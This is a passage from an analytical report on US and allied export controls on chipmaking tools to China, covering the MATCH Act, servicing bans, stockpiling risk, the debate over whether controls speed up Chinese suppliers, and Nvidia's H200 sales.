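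A servicing ban could also be expensive for other countries, because the same machines make older chips that manufacturers use worldwide. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some observers expect Washington to grant licences even if servicing becomes restricted, because a large fall in Chinese output could raise prices.

**Parts** matter because China's toolmakers aren't yet self-sufficient either. The Select Committee says equipment companies often buy half or more of their components from other firms, and Aishengna's immersion machines still contain critical Japanese parts. In the earlier example of a machine with five difficult subsystems, a ban that lowered each one's chance of being ready from 70% to 60% would cut the chance of having all five from 17% to 8%. Restricting parts puts less revenue at stake than restricting complete machines, but exporting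 governments would have to watch many small suppliers, and a valve or motor may have thousands of harmless uses.

**Skilled people** may matter most for learning, and they are the hardest to control. The October 2022 rules bar American citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence, but they don't bind a Dutch or Taiwanese engineer. CSET warned that broader limits could backfire by sending Chinese engineers home. A ban on servicing achieves part of the same goal with less of this risk, because it ends the regular contact through which a toolmaker's engineers teach a factory's staff.

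For output before 2028, the exporting countries would probably gain more from closing the leaks in the HBM rules than from adding another restriction on logic. Lithography matters more for the 2030s, and it is the main subject of the bill now before Congress.

### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion version. Its central provision would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Existing country-wide rules depend on a machine's accuracy, which is why the NXT:1980i remains available. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's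 exports of immersion machines are currently only partly restricted.

The original House bill went well beyond lithography. It also banned sales of cobalt deposition tools, cryogenic etching tools (which work at very low temperatures) and the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM. Its "covered facilities" included any factory linked to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC, and any Chinese maker of chip equipment. Any company would need a licence to service machines at these sites, and officials would refuse licences as a matter of policy. "Servicing" included remote diagnosis, software updates, training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". Factories that foreign companies already owned and ran in China were exempt.

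Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The United States could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps. After that, it would impose the controls itself on foreign-made equipment containing American technology. The original House text would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as making controls close to permanent.

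The House then narrowed its version. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that the new draft kept the country-wide ban on immersion machines but dropped many other restrictions, including the one on cryogenic etching. It still required licences for servicing at covered facilities but no longer required officials to refuse them. It cut the list of Chinese chipmakers that foreign firms could not supply to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and applied the ban only to factories already barred from buying American tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the amended bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8.

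The Senate text keeps the policy of refusing servicing licences and puts more emphasis on "positive incentives" for allies. The difference between the House and Senate versions over licences could determine how much effect the law has, although ChinaTalk calls the two identical in substance. When officials had discretion, they approved more than half of one toolmaker's applications to supply SMIC. If they treated servicing the same way, most machines might still be serviced.

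Neither bill has had a vote in the full House or Senate, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Faisal reports that negotiators want to attach the measure to the annual defence bill before 20 December. In July, Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that Democrats were blocking the Senate version of the defence bill for unrelated reasons. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, as saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year. A day later, ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) said that a vote could come that week.

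A forecaster should therefore distinguish at least three cases: no new law, a ban on sales with discretionary licences for servicing, and a ban on both sales and servicing. Treating "the MATCH Act passes" as a single event would hide the difference between the last two cases, which matters most.

### Arguments over the bill

Senator Ricketts, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, gives two reasons for it (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Chinese firms can use subsidiaries and front companies to get around rules that name particular buyers, and allied companies can sell and service equipment that American companies cannot. The Select Committee's figures support both points. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, also argues that China will eventually push ASML out of the market, regardless of what ASML sells it now.

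Some supporters of the MATCH Act overstate what it would achieve. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast says of the restricted tools, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". That would be fair if China had none, but it has more than 300 immersion machines, and even the strictest version of the bill would leave them in place.

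The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. If the bill passes, his government will ask Washington not to apply it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has likewise said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

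These objections to the method would apply even if the control worked perfectly, but they also affect how well it would work. According to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries in 1982 to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. The Netherlands and Japan have been negotiating over chip equipment for years, so the bill would be less of a shock. But Washington relies on the Dutch government to enforce the EUV ban, which is worth far more than a ban on older machines, and the bill would put that cooperation at some risk.

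ASML considers the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own equipment industry, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a DIGITIMES report. ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year.

Estimates of the cost differ because they count different things. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1–1.5 billion a year for servicing alone and up to $9 billion for all Chinese sales. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5–7 billion in sales was at risk, but expected ASML to redirect most of those sales to other customers. When he ran ASML, Peter Wennink similarly said that if China didn't build the factories, someone else would. The lasting cost could therefore be well below these estimates while demand for machines exceeds supply, and closer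 to them in a downturn.

China objects mainly to what it calls long-arm jurisdiction. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington told Freifeld that the United States was coercing other countries into a "technological blockade". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper, describes April 2026 regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that claim such jurisdiction. IO+ says that new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then be punished in one country for obeying the other. China might also tighten its restrictions on exports of raw materials that Western industry needs.

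### Why timing matters

A ban on a tool helps the countries imposing it most if it starts before the rival has bought many, and least once the rival can make its own. The ban on EUV machines started before ASML had delivered any to China, and Chinese-made ones probably won't be in large-scale use until the late 2030s. The ban has also cost little, as ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 without any Chinese buyers.

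Immersion machines are a different matter. IO+ reports that Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. A rough calculation shows how much this reduced the value of a ban. Suppose that:

- advanced logic needs 36 immersion machines at the end of 2026, and the number doubles every two years;
- half of China's 270 suitable machines are available for this work;
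- China bought 90 of the 270 in 2024 and another 90 in 2025.

A shortage begins when advanced logic production needs more machines than are available, and ends when Chinese machines can print 7 nm chips in large numbers. The last two columns use two different dates for the end of the shortage.

| Measure | Shortage begins | Years of shortage if Chinese machines arrive in 2033 | Years of shortage if they arrive in 2030 |
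|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban from the start of 2024 | Mid-2027 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Sales ban from the end of 2026 | Late 2030 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Ban on sales and servicing from the end of 2026, with a fifth of machines lost each year | Spring 2029 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

On these assumptions, waiting three years reduced the value of the sales ban by more than half, and a ban on servicing would recover about half of the loss. The dates depend heavily on how fast advanced production grows. They also leave out memory and older chips, which would be in short supply sooner if the government gave advanced logic priority for the machines.

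Advance warning makes the problem worse by giving the buyer time to stockpile. At the rate China bought immersion machines in 2024, it could buy 37 more in the 150 days that the bill allows for diplomacy, about as many as SMIC's advanced lines need today. The 90-day extension would raise the total to 59. Samsung's rush of HBM shipments in December 2024 shows the risk. The original House text would require officials to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they extended the deadline. An immediate temporary freeze on deliveries would be more effective, but only the Dutch government could impose one without a dispute.

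Restricting parts for Chinese toolmakers would instead target the date when China finishes its own machines. If it delayed that date from 2033 to 2034, every figure in the 2033 column would rise by a year. But if a sales ban led China to finish its machines two years sooner, the ban would lose nearly all of its 2.2-year benefit.

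## Weighing the claim that controls speed up the rival

The most disputed question about export controls is whether a ban would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking machines. Critics of the controls, including ASML, expect it would. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes René Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, as saying that controls can force "other ecosystems to grow up".

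As long as SMIC can buy the best foreign machines, it has little reason to try a Chinese one that may spoil its wafers. If a ban cuts off the foreign machines, Chinese suppliers get customers who can't go elsewhere, money for research, and production experience that they would not otherwise have had.

Controls defeat their own purpose only if the extra growth they cause among Chinese suppliers outweighs the foreign machines and chips that China has lost. It is easy to show that those suppliers have grown quickly, but harder to show that the controls caused the growth, and harder still to show that the extra growth outweighs the loss.

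### Growth at SMIC and the toolmakers

SMIC is having its best year. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's second-quarter revenue rose 36% from a year earlier, its profit nearly tripled to $479 million, and it used 93.7% of its capacity. It also told customers to expect higher prices, which it called "fairer pricing". *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports another record in the third quarter, with revenue of $3.19 billion, 91% of it from Chinese customers.

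According to James's headline, American sanctions gave SMIC a captive AI market. That is probably true of its 7 nm lines, since Huawei can't go back to TSMC. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong third quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Foreign foundries can still make most such chips for Chinese customers, so the controls don't explain that demand very well. TSMC also made a record profit that quarter without a captive market. Much of SMIC's growth must come from the worldwide AI boom.

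Chinese toolmakers are a better case for the critics. Their share of equipment purchases by Chinese factories more than tripled in the three years after the broad American controls of October 2022. The United States put SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei, on the Entity List in December 2024. By September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, SiCarrier had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders and a reported valuation of 65 billion yuan. Naura has orders stretching into 2027 and has started developing lithography machines.

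Chinese lithography machines are also getting some use in production. Ma reports a claim by SMEE that its dry machines, which don't use immersion, have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. At 100 wafers an hour, running 92% of the time, one machine would take about 12 years to process 10 million. That is useful experience for a company that once struggled to find customers, but very little compared with ASML's.

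Beijing created part of this captive market itself with its rule on buying Chinese equipment, which it might well keep even if Washington lifted every control. An industry analyst quoted by Ma goes further, saying China will replace foreign chips whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If so, the controls can't be speeding up the replacement much.

### What economists have measured

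Growth figures alone can't show what would have happened without controls, so economists have tried to find out by comparing Chinese firms affected by American restrictions with similar firms that weren't.

Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before the rule took effect. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Affected firms' imports of restricted goods fell by almost 90% from the United States and by 55% overall, so most could not simply switch to another foreign supplier.

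Other studies look at the Entity List. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, matched firms on the list with firms that had similar patent histories. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used the accounts of about 150 firms on the list. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* covers publicly traded manufacturers.

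| Study | Chinese firms affected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of restricted goods | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Liu and colleagues | Domestic suppliers of restricted goods | Patent applications related to those goods up 361% |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers on the Entity List | Research intensity up 17% in the next year |
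| Cao and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | Patent applications down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise because revenue falls. Albertson and colleagues estimate that a firm's revenue drops 35% in its first year on the list. If intensity rose 17% at such a firm, its research spending would fall by about a quarter.

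The effects also depend on a firm's place in the supply chain. A firm that loses its foreign supplier tends to shrink, while a domestic firm that might replace the supplier has more reason to innovate. Cao and colleagues likewise found a modest increase in patents in fields that supply technology to restricted fields. They attribute the fall in patents among listed firms entirely to those that had worked with American inventors. In the chip industry, SMIC and Huawei have lost foreign suppliers, while the toolmakers Naura and SMEE are potential replacements. The claim that controls speed up the rival is therefore more convincing for tools than for finished accelerators.

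The 361% increase, the largest figure in the table, started from a low base and probably came from a small number of firms, since the share of suppliers that applied for any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. When officials dropped the 18 categories, they also kept the goods with the most military value, which the Chinese government had its own reasons to develop. Those reasons could explain the increase, and the other matching methods that Liu and colleagues tried can't fully rule this out.

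The 58% fall in revenue may be too large, because Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether firms moved business to new companies. Firms linked to Huawei seem to have done this when buying chipmaking tools. SMIC has been on the list since 2020 and has not shrunk.

These studies make it plausible that controls lead Chinese firms to develop some tools sooner. None of them measures how many years sooner a firm could make a working substitute, and patents are a poor guide to that, so forecasters still have to guess.

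### Growing faster while falling further behind

Defenders of the controls point out that China wanted self-sufficiency long before they were imposed. SMEE dates from 2002, and Goldberg and colleagues date China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, to 2014. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that the controls therefore did not start the drive for self-sufficiency, and that they made it harder by cutting off tools and memory that China can't yet make reliably.

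This is a good answer to the claim that controls started China's effort, but not to the claim that they sped it up. For years Beijing wanted chipmakers to use Chinese machines, and most declined. Controls gave them a commercial reason to switch. Liu and colleagues found that the response to the 2007 rule came mainly from firms the state did not own, which fits this explanation.

Fast growth from a low base can still leave China worse off. SMIC's revenue is about $12.8 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Growth of 36% would add $4.6 billion, which TSMC could match by growing less than 4% from its 2025 revenue.

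The same point applies to computing power. Suppose Chinese factories make one unit of it in 2027, and China could import another five without controls. (Five times Huawei's estimated 2026 output would be about a fifth of Nvidia's.) Without controls, domestic output and imports both grow by 50% a year. With controls, China imports nothing, but domestic output doubles every year.

These assumptions favor the critics, since they have controls double the percentage growth rate of domestic output. Even so, China would get less computing power with controls than without them in every year until 2034, and its total since 2027 would not pull ahead until 2035. If controls raised domestic growth to 75% instead of 100%, China's annual supply with controls would not overtake its supply without them until 2039.

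Captive demand may also go to suppliers in other countries. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report that opposes broad controls, models a complete end to US-China chip trade. American firms lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, but mainland Chinese firms gain only about $9 billion. Most of the rest goes to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. Chinese firms would gain a larger share of sales in products that all these countries restrict, such as the best AI chips, but only if they could make enough of them.

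### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

The dispute over Nvidia's sales to China is about the same mechanism. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that America should not concede the Chinese market. The reasoning is that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they will order fewer from Huawei, which will then earn less and learn more slowly. Opponents reply that Huawei sells all the chips it can make anyway, so Nvidia's sales only add to China's computing power.

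The rules have changed several times. In 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Beijing was also cautious. In July, The Straits Times reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) that Chinese companies would have to say how many H200s they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. One aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import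 licenses* that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland.

In mid-July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived in China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Sales then rose sharply. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in its third quarter. But on 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips, and its forecasts now include no such sales.

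Two days later the US government restricted another route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. A Chinese company that had to keep its H200s abroad may therefore find it harder to use them there.

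### Whether demand or supply sets the limit

Suppose Chinese buyers want 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year at current prices, and Chinese factories can make 900,000. Buyers would take all of these and still want 600,000 more. Importing 200,000 H200s would raise China's total to 1.1 million without reducing Huawei's orders.

Now suppose the factories could make 1.6 million. They would already have spare capacity, so the same imports would cut their sales from 1.5 million to 1.3 million and leave China's total unchanged. Huawei would learn only slightly more slowly. If Chinese factories had already made 3 million H100-equivalents, losing 200,000 from the next year's output would leave their costs about 1.5% higher at a 20% learning rate.

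The evidence for 2026 clearly points to a shortage of both HBM and SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, says the quota under discussion was less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. Zhao expects chip capacity to be very tight in 2027 and the shortage to last until at least mid-2028. Computing chips may stay scarce after that.

Nvidia's sales therefore mostly added to China's total computing power. If an H200 costs about $30,000, the third-quarter sales amount to 80,000 chips, with 9% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. A full year of sales at that rate would equal 36% of that output.

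Selling China many more American chips could eventually take orders from Huawei, but it would also give China far more computing power. Just 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output would exceed all of Huawei's. Beijing could also keep those sales from slowing Huawei by cutting the import quota as soon as Chinese chips went unsold.

Nvidia's side has a better argument about software. A shortage of wafers doesn't stop Huawei from improving its software. That improvement depends on how many developers use its chips and report problems, and developers who get H200s may never move to Huawei. Competition could also hold down Huawei's prices, though the effect on its research would be modest. If Huawei earned $12 billion from AI chips, a 10% price cut would cost it $1.2 billion, about 5% of its research budget.

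The same test gives different results for different controls. Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools have long had more trouble finding willing customers than building machines, so a ban on foreign tools does give them experience. Extra orders help Aishengna less, because it is short of parts. CXMT falls in between, since a shortage of foreign HBM gives it a reason to switch wafers to HBM from more profitable ordinary memory. The HBM control limits Huawei now and probably speeds up CXMT.

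Unsold Ascend chips, falling prices and idle advanced capacity at SMIC would suggest that imported chips are displacing Chinese ones. Until those signs appear, it makes sense to count each imported chip as an addition to China's supply.

### What a delay is worth

A control that sets China back two years now but helps it later may be worthwhile, depending on when computing power matters most. Suppose the main concern is how much computing power China has when AI can first do the work of the best human researchers. The delay is most valuable if AI reaches that point while the delay lasts. If AI reaches it earlier, the delay comes too late. If AI reaches it much later, China has had time to catch up, although it may still own fewer chips.

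The table compares two delays of equal length for two people with different expectations. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Two-year delay | Chance that such AI arrives during it, short expectations | Chance that such AI arrives during it, long expectations |
|---|---|---|
| HBM supply, from 2027 to 2029 | 50% | 5% |
| Chinese immersion machines for 7 nm, from 2033 to 2035 | 5% | 15% |

If the HBM and lithography delays would each deprive China of the same amount of computing power, someone who expects advanced AI soon should value the HBM delay ten times as much as the lithography delay. Someone who expects it much later should value the HBM delay a third as much as the lithography delay. In either case, the leader has to use the time well, for example by making its AI systems safer or more secure, or the same problems will arrive later.

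Expectations also determine how much the backfire argument matters. The next table uses the earlier example, in which controls end imports but make domestic output double every year instead of growing by 50%.

| China's total from 2027 to the end of | With controls | Without controls | With controls, as a share of without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 7 | 28.5 | 25% |
| 2031 | 31 | 79 | 39% |
| 2033 | 127 | 193 | 66% |
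| 2035 | 511 | 449 | 114% |
| 2037 | 2,047 | 1,026 | 200% |

If AI reaches that level at the end of 2029, controls will have cut China's total by three quarters, and faster domestic growth will hardly have mattered. If it takes until the end of 2037, controls will have doubled the total. Washington would also have less leverage by then, because China would no longer need the restricted products. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about controls in general.

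The controls leave China with two doublings less computing power in 2029 but one doubling more in 2037. For someone undecided between those dates who counts every doubling equally, the controls are worth having unless the chance of the later date is above two thirds. But the gain in 2037 depends on China's domestic output doubling every year for a decade, which would be very hard without EUV. If output grew by 75% a year instead, China's total computing power at the end of 2037 would still be 39% lower with controls than without them.
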